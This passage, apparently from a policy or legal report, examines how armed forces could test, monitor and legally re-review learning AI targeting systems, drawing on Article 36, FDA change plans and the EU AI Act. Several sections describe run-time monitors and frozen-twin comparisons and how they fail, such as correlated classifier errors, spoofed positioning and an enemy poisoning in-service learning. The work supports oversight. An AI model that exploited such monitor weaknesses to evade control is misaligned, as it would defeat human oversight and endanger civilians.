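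A rule that every update must pass without an error would also reject good models. A version with a true error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the bound, has only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. If every weekly update were this good, the rule would still reject about 13 a year. The ministry could allow one or two errors, but would then have to accept a looser bound or run more trials.

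Smaller tests cost less but provide weaker evidence. If the system changes weekly and each version completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on each version's failure rate is about 1%. Evaluators can pool ten weeks of results into 3,000 clean trials only if all ten versions behave alike, which the tests were supposed to establish.

According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, a revised model may have to go through verification and validation again, and programmes will need to keep and fund test teams they might otherwise have disbanded after fielding. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, likewise want the Pentagon to treat testing as a process that begins early in a system's life rather than as a single event.

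### Testing a system that keeps changing

Testing every update misses changes that a system makes by learning in service, because these happen without an update. The Department of Defense says in its guidebook on autonomous systems that such learning is not yet widespread and that test results for it are "only a snapshot". It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces. People may barely notice the change, but testers would have to find out whether it was sensible and how the vehicle now handles other brown ground.

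Testers of a learning system need to examine how it adapts as well as how it performs today. They could let 20 copies learn through 20 different simulated campaigns and then test each copy. Each campaign would count as only one independent trial, however many pictures the testers show each copy. If all 20 copies still perform well at the end, the testers could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 14% of such campaigns would produce a bad copy. They would need far more campaigns if the learning depends on rare events.

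In recent work on AI agents with memory, Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. One is that evidence stays current until someone declares a change to the system. They describe an agent that tracks shipping for successive officers on watch. It stores its inferences along with the observations and does not mark which is which. Weeks later, those inferences affect its answers, although the software and version number are the same and nothing has prompted a new test. Erasing or freezing the memory would preserve the tested state, but the officers need the memory to do their work.

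One option is to keep a frozen twin, a copy of the agent in its tested state, and periodically give it a sample of the inputs that the fielded agent received. If their answers increasingly differ, the fielded agent's behavior has moved away from what was tested. The comparison would not show which is right, since the fielded agent's memory may have improved it. It would also miss an enemy's trick that fools both, because their answers would still agree.

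Work on how far test evidence carries forward is still mostly a research programme. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from the properties of agents without running operational tests. They also exclude classical machine learning, so their findings do not transfer directly to an image classifier in a weapon. A primary unresolved question, in their view, is how much change should lead to a new assessment. Meanwhile, they report, the Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026, with agents meant to scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

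### How many uses it takes to notice a problem

Monitoring a system in service has one great advantage over testing, because the conditions are real. In principle, every use is another trial. Suppose the drone's true error rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.5%. The number of verified uses needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.005)} \approx 598$$

But a drone whose error rate had stayed at 0.1% would also have a 45% chance of making at least one error in 598 uses. A single error therefore does not show that the drone has deteriorated. If the army grounded the fleet after every error, it would often ground drones that had not deteriorated, and commanders would probably start ignoring the alarm.

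Waiting for several errors before raising the alarm works better. If the army checks 1,900 uses and raises the alarm at five or more errors, it has about a 96% chance of catching the rise to 0.5% and only a 4% chance of a false alarm at 0.1%. But this takes longer. If people can verify only one use in ten, the army needs about 19,000 uses to check 1,900, compared with about 5,980 to check 598. At an error rate of 0.5%, the drones would make about 95 errors during those 19,000 uses, and nobody would have checked most of them.

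Verifying one in ten uses may be optimistic, because someone has to establish what the object really was. The enemy may hold the ground, and an explosion may destroy the evidence. A dead man's clothes may not show whether he was fighting, and witnesses may be afraid to speak or have reasons to lie. Strike records are often incomplete and leave out whatever the system passed over. Tracking harm to civilians is a separate task with its own difficulties.

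The uses people can verify are also unlikely to be a random sample of all uses. For example, if 30% of vehicles are in villages and inspectors can reach only sites in open country, they will record an error rate of 0.05% when the true rate is 0.635%. Checking more sites in open country will make them more confident in the 0.05% figure without correcting it.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives conservative bounds on the total failure rate when records are imperfect, including when the assessor is unsure whether the failures were false positives (false reports) or false negatives (missed targets). The method is for civilian vehicles, and a military reviewer would probably want separate bounds on the two kinds of error.

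Engineers can also look for warning signs without knowing the correct answer for each image. They can make a change that should not matter, such as slightly dimming an image, and see whether the classifier changes its answer. This detects inconsistency, but not an error that the model makes every time. They can also count how many of the drone's recent images show villages. A few hundred images are enough to reveal a rise from 2% to 30%. Engineers can then combine the new share with the separate error rates from the original tests to estimate an overall error rate of 0.635%, before anyone has inspected a single strike. The estimate will be wrong if the error rates within each setting have changed too, but it is still an early reason to investigate further.

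### Writing down when the evidence lapses

Claims-based assurance can organise all this. Its main product is an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Richard and colleagues stress the connecting argument, which explains why results from test conditions support a claim about the system in service. Without that argument, a programme can have a precise claim and many test reports that do not support the claim.

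*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this approach for the US armed forces. Most of the team that wrote it works in the Pentagon's chief AI office. The top-level claim in the case is that the system, "while operating within its defined scope", will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Developers break this into smaller claims, gather evidence for each and submit the case for acceptance before fielding. They also write a plan for monitoring, retraining and handling incidents after fielding. The plan must provide for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when people identify unanticipated risks.

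Kapusta and colleagues make continued assurance depend on the system staying within scope, remaining effective and keeping its risks acceptable. They also require continued monitoring, so a force that stopped monitoring a system could no longer claim assurance for it, even if nobody had reported a problem. The scope condition makes this form of assurance quite different from an approval that lasts for life.

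An assurance case has natural places to record such conditions. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns an AI model of British airspace, lists separate entries for context and assumptions alongside the claims and evidence. For the drone, part of the case might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Lapses when |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | It wrongly reports fewer than 0.1% of civilian vehicles in open country | Verified errors reach the alarm level |
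| Context | Daylight flights over one named region, April to September | The army flies it elsewhere, at night or in winter |
| Evidence | No errors by version 4.1 in 3,000 independent trials | Engineers install another version |
| Assumption | Vehicles in the trials resemble those in the region | Recent images show many vehicles of other types |
| Assumption | Engineers review recent images every week | They miss two reviews in a row |

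Each entry also needs a named owner who has to act when it lapses. Richard and colleagues recommend expiry conditions and assigned ownership for uncertainty that testing cannot remove. In American software programmes, some of this could go into the Test Strategy, the plan for testing a capability through its life. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) describes that document as the main place where a programme turns its AI assurance needs into tests.

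According to the Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems, assurance cases take a lot of time, can become hard to manage, and make it difficult to calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Nobody can combine the bounds for ten separate claims into one percentage without knowing how the errors are related. Kapusta and colleagues set no required level of performance or acceptable risk, and they leave it to developers to set the criteria by which others express confidence in the system. A developer who wants the system accepted has a reason to choose easy criteria, so someone independent should probably approve the criteria.

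When an entry lapses, the army loses its evidence for the claim, although the drone may perform as well with version 4.2 as it did with 4.1, or even better. The entry's owner has to run new trials, narrow the claim to conditions that the remaining evidence covers, or tell the reviewer that her approval now rests on less evidence than she thought.

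## Approving future change in advance

If a reviewer approves version 4.1 of a drone's image classifier, part of her evidence no longer applies once engineers install version 4.2. She could prepare for this by examining possible future behaviours during the review and deciding which to accept. The behaviours she accepts make up the approved range of change. The review still takes place on one date, but its conclusion can hold for later versions that stay within that range.

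### The condition such a review has to meet

The legal scholars who proposed separating optimisation from modification want every review of a learning weapon, including the one before fielding, to cover its present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably come to do before the next review. They base this on the preventive purpose of Article 36, under which a state decides whether a weapon is lawful before using it. If a vehicle learns a new behaviour in March and lawyers examine it in June, it may have fought for three months in a way that nobody reviewed.

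Let $R_k$ be the set of behaviours that the system has at review $k$ or could reasonably reach before review $k+1$. Let $L$ be the set of behaviours with which the state could lawfully use it in the approved conditions. The condition is then

$$R_k \subseteq L$$

The scholars state their condition in words, and this notation only restates it. A "behaviour" here means a general way of responding, including how often the system makes mistakes. A single wrong report does not put a classifier outside $L$, because a state may be able to use an imperfect classifier lawfully.

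In practice, nobody can list everything in $L$, so the reviewer works with an approved range $A_k$ that she has actually examined:

$$R_k \subseteq A_k \subseteq L$$

Approving future changes in advance relies on an engineering claim that the system will stay within the approved range and a legal claim that everything within that range is acceptable. A review can fail on either claim, and lawyers are poorly placed to check the engineering claim by themselves.

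The condition requires only sufficient certainty, and the scholars do not give a number. A suitable threshold depends partly on the size of the fleet. Suppose each of 200 vehicles learns separately and has a 1% chance of leaving the approved range before the next review. The chance that at least one leaves that range is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%.

### How far a system can move between reviews

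The armed ground vehicle from earlier shows what the engineering claim involves. Its bias, which it adds to every object's score, starts at −4.0, and each confirmed object changes it by the error times 0.2. The error cannot exceed 1 in either direction, so one update moves the bias by 0.2 at most. After $n$ updates, the bias must lie between

$$-4.0 - 0.2n \quad \text{and} \quad -4.0 + 0.2n$$

Suppose the reviewer has accepted any bias from −4.5 to −3.5. The vehicle is certain to stay in that range for only two updates, because a third could take it to −3.4. In the earlier example with the tanks, each update moved the bias by only 0.05, so the vehicle would have stayed in range for ten updates. A worst-case guarantee can be far stricter than experience seems to justify, but relying on experience means assuming that the next month will resemble the last.

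This model is unusually easy to review because only one number, the bias, changes. Raising the bias can only add to the objects the vehicle reports, so the vehicle makes the most false reports at −3.5 and misses the most tanks at −4.5. Engineers can test those two versions and know that every version between them makes no more false reports than the first and misses no more tanks than the second.

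The shortcut soon stops working as more parameters change. Twenty adjustable parameters have over a million combinations of highest and lowest values, and in a network with several layers the worst behaviour may lie somewhere between the extremes. Small limits on each parameter don't help much either. Suppose a simple model has a million weights, each multiplied by an input of about 0.5, and the rules allow each weight to move by one hundred-thousandth. If every weight moves in the least helpful direction, the total shifts by

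$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.00001 = 5$$

That is more than the 4.0 that an object originally needed for the vehicle to report it. Ordinary training is unlikely to line up every change this way, although an enemy who can influence the training data may try to do so. Engineers can calculate guaranteed limits for small networks, but for large ones the calculation tends to take a great deal of computing or to give limits too loose to use.

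Retraining is different because no one can calculate what a supplier will send next year. Reviewers therefore have to define the approved range of changes with a rule about which versions the armed forces may install.

### Freezing the model

The simplest way to limit the behaviours a system can reach is to stop it from learning in service. Kwik lists a ban on such learning among the safeguards proposed for military AI, and thinks armed forces should adopt such measures where feasible. Engineers can check that a model has not changed by comparing a digital fingerprint of its file with that of the reviewed file.

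The check has to cover everything that shapes the system's answers, including an AI agent's memory, its instructions and any database it consults.

Freezing a model prevents in-service learning from changing its parameters. It also prevents changes from retraining, but only if the armed forces refuse updates too. It does not address drift, new uses or hidden flaws like the one in Kwik's drones. Kwik criticises fixed measures such as disabling online learning because they often treat uncertainty as a static problem.

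A frozen system also can't correct itself when conditions change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on European rules for medical AI, describes how static models gradually become less accurate as patients, clinical practice and measuring conditions change, while adaptive models can compensate. Yet manufacturers often sell static models because a significant change may require another costly assessment. A defence ministry that demanded a full legal review of every small change might give its suppliers the same incentive, and soldiers would then use older models for longer.

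### Limiting what the system may learn

A less drastic option is to let the system learn some things and not others. The military lawyer William Boothby thinks it seems legally and ethically acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians and other protected people or objects more reliably. He considers it unacceptable for a weapon to learn to loosen constraints that people set to reflect targeting law. For cases in between, he wants testing to establish how the learning is limited and whether all its possible outcomes would comply with the law.

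Engineers can build some limits on change into the software. Suppose an armed vehicle must not fire within 200 metres of anyone it recognises as a civilian. Engineers can set that distance in ordinary code that the learning process cannot alter, and let only the recognition software learn. The vehicle then cannot learn to reduce the distance to 150 metres, even if doing so would let it hit more targets.

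A constraint can, however, lose its effect without anyone loosening it. If the recogniser learns to mistake shepherds for fighters, the 200-metre rule stays in the code but no longer protects them.

Boothby's two cases can also occur in the same update. Suppose a recogniser wrongly classes 2% of civilians as fighters, whatever they wear. In a test on 900 civilians in light clothing and 100 in dark clothing, it makes 18 errors on those in light clothing and two on those in dark. It then learns that local civilians mostly wear light clothing. When the test is repeated, errors fall to nine for light clothing and rise to six for dark. Total errors fall from 20 to 15, so the system is better at recognising civilians overall, but a civilian in dark clothing is now three times as likely to be mistaken for a fighter. A limit on learning therefore needs a maximum error rate for each group that matters,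 which requires someone to identify those groups.

One practical way to limit change is an acceptance test. The system prepares an update, runs it on a stored set of images, and installs it only if the results stay within the approved range. No one has to predict what every change in the parameters will do, and the test also works for updates that engineers write. However, the system can still change in any way that the stored images do not reveal.

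### Limits that apply while the system runs

Engineers can also let the model change but restrict what it can make the weapon do. In 2018, the Office of the Secretary of Defense recommended this for the most demanding adaptive systems, whose behaviour ordinary testing cannot fully cover. Starting early in development, engineers would build in a run-time architecture that limits the system to allowed, predictable and recoverable behaviours.

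In a typical design, a small separate program called a monitor sits between the model and the weapon. When the model proposes an action, such as firing at an object, the monitor checks it against fixed limits, such as those on place, time and number of shots. If the action is within those limits, the weapon carries it out. Otherwise the monitor blocks it and switches to a fallback, such as holding fire and alerting the operator. Michael Meier, the US Army adviser, argued for a similar approach in 2016. He wrote that a weapon that fails to perform as intended should stop and prompt its operator for instructions, and should be protected against tampering.

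With a monitor, a reviewer no longer has to predict everything the model might learn. If the monitor blocks every shot outside a marked area, the weapon will not fire outside that area even after the model learns, drifts or is retrained, provided the weapon's positioning is accurate. A monitor with a few hundred lines of code is also much easier to examine than a network with millions of parameters.

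The fallback also has to be safe. A ground vehicle can usually stop and wait, but a missile ten seconds from impact may have no safe place to divert to.

Limits on place and time depend on fairly simple measurements, though an enemy can jam or fake satellite positioning. A limit such as "do not fire at civilians" requires the monitor to recognise civilians, and it then inherits the recogniser's mistakes. Suppose the main classifier wrongly reports 2% of civilian vehicles in villages as military. If the monitor consults the same classifier, it will approve every one of those mistakes. A second recogniser that misses 5% of civilian vehicles would seem to cut the rate to

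$$2\% \times 5\% = 0.1\%$$

but only if the two make their mistakes independently. They may not, because a vehicle half hidden behind a wall is hard for both. If the second recogniser also fails on half of the vehicles that the first gets wrong, the combined rate is 1%, ten times the hoped-for figure. Using a different type of sensor for the second recogniser should help, but testers would still have to measure how often both fail together.

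The three means deal with different changes, so a careful ministry would probably combine them:

| Source of change | Freezing | Limits on learning | Run-time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-service learning | Stops changes to the model | Keep it in range, if engineers can bound or test it | Block actions outside the limits |
| Retraining or replacement | Only with a ban on updates | Only if updates must meet the same limits | Block actions outside the limits |
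| Drift | No | Not by themselves, though permitted learning may compensate | Only where the monitor can measure the problem |
| New use | No | No | Where place, time or numbers define the use |
| New knowledge | No | No | No, but engineers can quickly add a limit |

### Change plans for medical devices

US medical device regulation has a working system for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again.

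FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance and release the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. The guidance isn't binding, although the law behind it is. FDA (2025) has since reissued the guidance under the same title with the same three parts.

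The changes must keep the device within its intended use. FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for the range of automatic updates. Manufacturers should also state how often the device will change and whether every copy will change in the same way. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, a significant change will probably need a new application, and FDA can ask a court to stop sales or seize the devices.

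One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original version did. A retrained model that meets both criteria can go into use. In another version of the example, retraining leaves the false alarm and detection rates unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. Advertising this ability would require a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

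The plan covers the method as well as the result. In another example, a manufacturer retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer needs a new application even though FDA had accepted that type of change.

Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from chest scans. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe an update to it made under such a plan. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and returns to the first model if that information is missing. The team, which included staff of the manufacturer, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version found 37 of the 83 cases, up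 from 34, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients, up from 86.6%.

These gains were too small to show that the update was better, but the plan required only evidence that it was not much worse. The manufacturer had set the largest acceptable loss in advance at 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of cases found ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so its lower end was well within that limit.

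Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168. The counts evidently use different lists of devices, but in both, most devices have no plan. Dabek's team concluded that some barriers to using the plans remain unidentified. One may be that a manufacturer can list only changes it already expects, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that developers of innovative devices often cannot foresee changes.

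### The EU's rule on changes determined in advance

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies a similar idea to AI in general. Before providers sell a "high-risk" system, such as one used in hiring, credit or policing, or put it into service, they must check that it meets the Act's requirements. This check is called a conformity assessment. Article 3(23) of the 2024 text defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

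Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same organisation keeps using the system (the European Commission's *Article 43* has the official wording). For systems that keep learning in service, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and recorded it in the technical documentation.

Article 15(4) also requires developers of learning systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. An armed vehicle creates this kind of loop if it records every object it strikes as a confirmed target and then learns from those records.

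The European rule is much less detailed than the American one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the changes. A provider might write "improvements in accuracy from new data" and claim that nearly any retraining was planned. For many stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so no outside regulator has to accept the range of changes first.

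There is little experience to show how strictly authorities will interpret this. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, dates the law firm CMS also gives.

The Act does not cover AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It can therefore serve only as a model for reviewing a targeting classifier built for an air force.

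### What a weapons reviewer could borrow

The American plan has the right structure for approving a range of changes in advance. It describes specific changes, sets the tests beforehand, and requires a comparison of each new version with the original and another decision for any change it doesn't cover. A plan for the drone's classifier might allow engineers to retrain it on disguised vehicles of types it already recognises. They could install the retrained version if its false reports stayed within the agreed limit in every tested setting. Adding a new type of target would need another review.

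Such a plan could help with the enemy who puts tyres on tanks, even if the reviewer did not foresee the tyres. She can require engineers to collect civilian objects that resemble any new disguise and test the update on them. The engineers could hardly collect 3,000 independent examples in a few hours, so she might accept a test on 300, with its looser bound, provided an officer checks each report until they have tested more.

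Weapons reviews should not copy the medical margins. A loss of 10 percentage points may be tolerable in software that assists a doctor who has other evidence. If a weapon correctly rejects 99% of civilian vehicles as targets, the same margin would let that figure fall to 89%, and the weapon would wrongly identify 11 times as many as targets. Patients may also benefit from the device that puts them at risk, while civilians near a target usually get no benefit from the weapon.

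Medical tests also rely on future patients being reasonably like past ones. Patients do change, but not in order to evade the classifier. An enemy who learned the approved range could look for disguises that the permitted updates would not cover, or feed misleading examples to a system that learns in service. The plan would therefore have to include tests by people trying to defeat the update, and the armed forces would need to keep parts of the plan secret.

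That secrecy removes much of the outside scrutiny that supports the medical scheme. FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes and the tests, and that manufacturers tell users what an update has altered. A ministry can and should still tell its own crews about changes, because a soldier who knows the old version's weaknesses may not know the new one's. But the reviewer usually works for the same government that wants the weapon, and no separate agency can seize the weapon if engineers ignore the plan.

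Outcome data may be the hardest thing to replace. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues had surgical tissue from 94.7% of their patients, so they could check both versions against a well-supported diagnosis. Strike records are seldom that complete. Engineers could still run an acceptance test on images they had already labelled, but they would have much less evidence of whether an approved update worked as expected in war.

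American law expressly exempts changes made under an authorised plan from a new application, but Article 36 has no such clause. A state would have to argue that a change within the approved range does not make the weapon new, because the original review already covered it. That argument fits Buchan's material-change test fairly well, but it fits British policy less easily because the policy makes no exception for changes the lawyers expected.

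## Repeating the review during the operational life

A plan for future changes covers only the changes that people foresaw. An enemy may find a disguise that no permitted update can counter, or engineers may discover a fault the reviewer had no reason to look for. Some governments and scholars therefore want legal review to continue after fielding. They disagree about whether the law already requires this, and continued review would take staff and data that many armed forces probably lack.

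### What continued review would involve

In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021), Tobias Vestner and Rossi described run-time verification, an idea they thought was gaining support. Verification is an engineer's check that a system meets its written specification. The article explains that this check generally comes before the legal review, but under this proposal it would also continue while the system operates. The armed forces would certify a system for a limited set of situations and admit that their testing had been incomplete. Developers would then monitor the system in use and report to regulators, so that people could reassess and correct it if necessary.

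This works best for things a machine can measure, such as place and time, and the same is true of the run-time limits that engineers can build into a weapon. People still have to find out what a drone hit to learn whether it struck civilians.

Australia has made continued review official policy. In its April 2024 guide to legal reviews, quoted by Buchan, the Australian defence department writes that it will extend the review of an autonomous weapon system "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use". Because the passage concerns autonomous weapons, it would cover a classifier on a drone that fires by itself, but perhaps not the same classifier in a program that only advises an officer.

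Kwik calls his version iterative review. He takes it from work by Bakirtzis and co-authors on certifying autonomous systems, and says commercial software companies and drug regulators already use similar methods. He describes the review as provisional, longitudinal, adaptive and proactive. An approval is provisional because it records what the reviewer reasonably believes on the information available, and she expects to revise it. The review is longitudinal because it has no cut-off date. It is adaptive if she can change the conditions on a weapon as soon as new data arrive, without a long procedure. It is proactive if the armed forces collect data from deployments instead of waiting for complaints.

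A state that worked this way would be fielding weapons without a guarantee that it could use them lawfully. Kwik admits that this will make some people uneasy and doubts that anyone can fully resolve the problem. He defends the approach by arguing that many lawyers already assess only the use expected at the time of the review. He thinks it is enough for the reviewer to be reasonably convinced, on the information she can reasonably get, that the weapon complies with the law.

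That seems fair for a ministry that has tested its weapon thoroughly, and Kwik assumes that the state has done so and is acting in good faith. But a ministry in a hurry could field a half-tested weapon, call the approval provisional and promise to set up the monitoring later. A reviewer can guard against this by refusing provisional approval until the monitoring works.

### One fault, from the first reports to a new version

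Following one fault through the process makes these proposals easier to judge. Suppose six units fly the same armed drone. In its original tests, the drone's frozen classifier, version 4.1, reported 0.1% of civilian vehicles as military. The drones record the camera footage and the classifier's outputs, as Kwik recommends. Over two weeks, each unit manages to confirm that 300 of the vehicles its drones filmed were civilian, and finds that the classifier had reported one of them as military.

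No single commander has much reason to worry, because even if the error rate is still 0.1%, a unit that checks 300 vehicles has a 26% chance of finding at least one error. But together the units have found six errors in 1,800 vehicles, when they should have expected about two. The chance of six or more is only about 1%. An officer at headquarters who sees all the reports can therefore notice a problem that none of the six commanders could. This is why Kwik wants units to send reports to each other as well as up to the reviewers, and somebody has to be responsible for adding them up.

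Headquarters now has to decide whether to ground the drones, restrict them or let them fly as before, before anyone knows the cause of the errors. If the true error rate is now 0.33%, as the six errors suggest, and the drones look at 400 civilian vehicles a day, they will wrongly report about 28 vehicles in the three weeks it takes to produce a fix. Most of those mistakes should do no harm if headquarters orders an officer to check every report before a drone fires. This order may protect more people than a faster legal opinion would, and headquarters can give it on the first day.

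Engineers then find that all six images show tractors with metal plates that farmers have welded on for protection. The supplier retrains the classifier on such tractors and delivers version 4.2. Government testers should check the new version themselves, since the supplier wants it accepted. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires British teams that develop or use AI to test a system's existing behaviours as well as its new ones after an update. So the testers would run version 4.2 on plated tractors and on the tanks, lorries and buses that version 4.1 already handled well.

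The reviewer decides whether the armed forces can lawfully use the drone with version 4.2, and on what conditions. She might approve it but keep the officer's check until the units have verified enough vehicles in the field. The commander or the head of the programme decides separately whether to install it, and could still refuse, for example because version 4.2 misses more tanks.

Going back to an older version helps when an update caused the fault, but it would not have helped here because the classifier had this weakness from the start. If the drones learned in service, headquarters could also switch the learning off. It would then have to choose between the current parameters, which contain whatever went wrong, and the reviewed ones, which lack everything the drones have since learned about the enemy's disguises.

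In this example, about five weeks pass between the first error and the new version. Kwik expects that a new review system would probably take longer to become effective than the month that his two invented incidents lasted. He therefore combines it with having commanders in the field act, since they can stop using a weapon the same day.

### Whether Article 36 requires it

Article 36 applies to the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a new weapon. A weapon that soldiers have used for three years has already been through whichever of these stages apply to it. W. Hays Parks, a longtime law-of-war lawyer at the Pentagon, wrote in 2005 that the words "new" and "acquisition or adoption" make the duty prospective, so a state must review weapons it is about to take into service but not necessarily those it already has. He added that an illegal weapon does not get a "free pass" just because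 a state bought it before joining the Protocol.

A weapon that learns is hard to fit into this reading. If the whole review takes place before fielding, the reviewer has to foresee everything the weapon might learn during years of war, which may be impossible unless engineers have tightly limited its learning. But if she waits to see what it learns, soldiers may use the new behaviour in combat before she examines it, which defeats the purpose of a preventive review.

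The legal scholars who proposed separating optimisation from modification would require each review to also cover what the weapon could learn before the next one. If the reviewers predict this correctly each time, no behaviour reaches the battlefield unreviewed, and the series of reviews satisfies Article 36. The scholars also think later reviews would help a state meet its duty to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military.

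Accepting this solution also means accepting limits on learning. If learning could take a vehicle outside its approved range within two days, lawyers must review it every two days or engineers must slow its learning. If neither is possible, the state should not let it learn in service. Some armies may welcome periodic review as a way to field learning weapons sooner, but on this view it would also rule out some of those weapons.

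Kwik makes a weaker claim, presenting iterative review as a recommendation for what the law should become. He finds it difficult to derive a continuing duty from the four stages in the treaty, and even harder from the more limited customary rule. He still urges states that have the resources for iterative review to adopt it. On his account, a state that reviewed a learning weapon once before adoption and never again would probably not have violated Article 36.

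Kwik thinks that commanders must act once they learn of a danger to civilians, because the law requires them to take precautions against foreseeable risks. He accepts that if nobody monitors the results of attacks, a risk may never become foreseeable, and then nobody can call a commander unreasonable for ignoring it. This creates an awkward incentive, because an army that avoids looking at its mistakes could have fewer duties than one that investigates them. The Protocol's separate duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians may solve this problem. Kwik notes that this duty would support his proposal on a more permissive reading of the law, but he does not rely on it.

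Buchan argues that only a material change requires a new review, and he cites the Australian guide as an example of the continuous review he rejects. His position saves work later but makes the first review much more demanding. He accepts that a learning system may develop unlawful behaviour after fielding and that even comprehensive testing has limits. In his view, technical experts have to convince the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, she may have to restrict it to defensive use or to stable and predictable surroundings, or require direct human control at all times. If those conditions are impossible or inadequate, she may have to reject it. Reviewers who applied this strictly would probably keep many learning weapons out of service, so the question of reviewing them again would seldom arise.

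Buchan's reading and the Australian policy may differ little in practice. An army has to monitor a learning weapon to know when it has changed materially, and Australian lawyers will presumably not keep writing new opinions if nothing has changed. The difference matters when an army does no monitoring at all. Under the Australian policy, the lawyers have then failed to do something their government said they would do. Under Buchan's reading, the state has violated Article 36 only if a material change took place, which would be very hard to prove without monitoring.

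Kwik and Buchan seem right that the treaty's wording contains no general duty to keep reviewing a frozen model that nobody has altered. Their case is weaker for a weapon built to learn, because a duty to prevent unlawful use would achieve little if a state could fulfil it by examining only the weapon's starting condition. For such weapons, the better reading is that the treaty requires a forward-looking series of reviews, even though the drafters in 1977 can hardly have had weapons that learn in mind.

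Apart from Article 36, a duty to monitor might also rest on the customary obligation to ensure respect for the laws of war, from which Buchan derives his narrower duty of review. That obligation is not tied to the stages of procurement and continues for as long as the weapon is in use. One could therefore argue that it requires a state to monitor a weapon the state knows may change, though Buchan does not make that argument.

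### Data, staff and suppliers

A government that wanted to review its weapons in service would still have trouble getting the evidence. Lawyers and testers can't easily visit a vehicle at the front. Drones can send their records back by radio, but the enemy may jam the signal. A drone that crashes into its target destroys any records it hasn't sent, and reviewers often most need the images from the last few seconds.

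The workload also grows quickly if every vehicle learns separately. Suppose an army has 200 such vehicles, and a small team needs two working days to review one. Reviewing all of them every month takes 400 team-days, or about 20 full-time teams. If the vehicles pooled their data and ran the same model, one team could finish in two days. An army might sensibly give up some local adaptation in return, even if a vehicle in the mountains then worked slightly less well.

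In their 2017 study for SIPRI, Boulanin and Verbruggen described research on systems that would report on their own learning, so that users could tell when a new legal review might be necessary. These reports would need to include test results, because a lawyer could not judge the effect of the learning from the number of parameters that had changed. The armed forces would also have to keep the stored test images out of the learning process, because a system that trained on them could report excellent results while its performance in the field got worse.

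There may not be enough people qualified to read the reports. Buchan says that a reviewer need not be an engineer, but she must understand how developers trained the system, what the test results mean and how the system is likely to behave. She also needs to know law beyond the laws of war. If an update lets a system track people across a city, for instance, she may have to decide whether the right to privacy applies to them during a war abroad, which is difficult even for specialists. On the technical side, the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledged in its 2024 directive that it had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific roles.

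Kwik suggests that governments require manufacturers to build monitoring into their products, which would make data cheaper to collect. But a government cannot tell from field data what a company used to train its latest version. Under the British directive, the person responsible for the risk must have appropriate access to information about a model, including its known errors and weaknesses, before anyone reuses or retrains it. A small country that buys ten drones has little bargaining power to insist on such access.

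Collecting the data also takes resources from other work. Kwik notes that detailed tracking of civilian harm after every attack may divert critical equipment from other operations. A surveillance aircraft circling over the site of yesterday's strike can't also look for an ambush on the road ahead. Commanders will sometimes have good reasons to send the aircraft to the road, which will leave the reviewer with less evidence.

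### Letting units and theatres review changes

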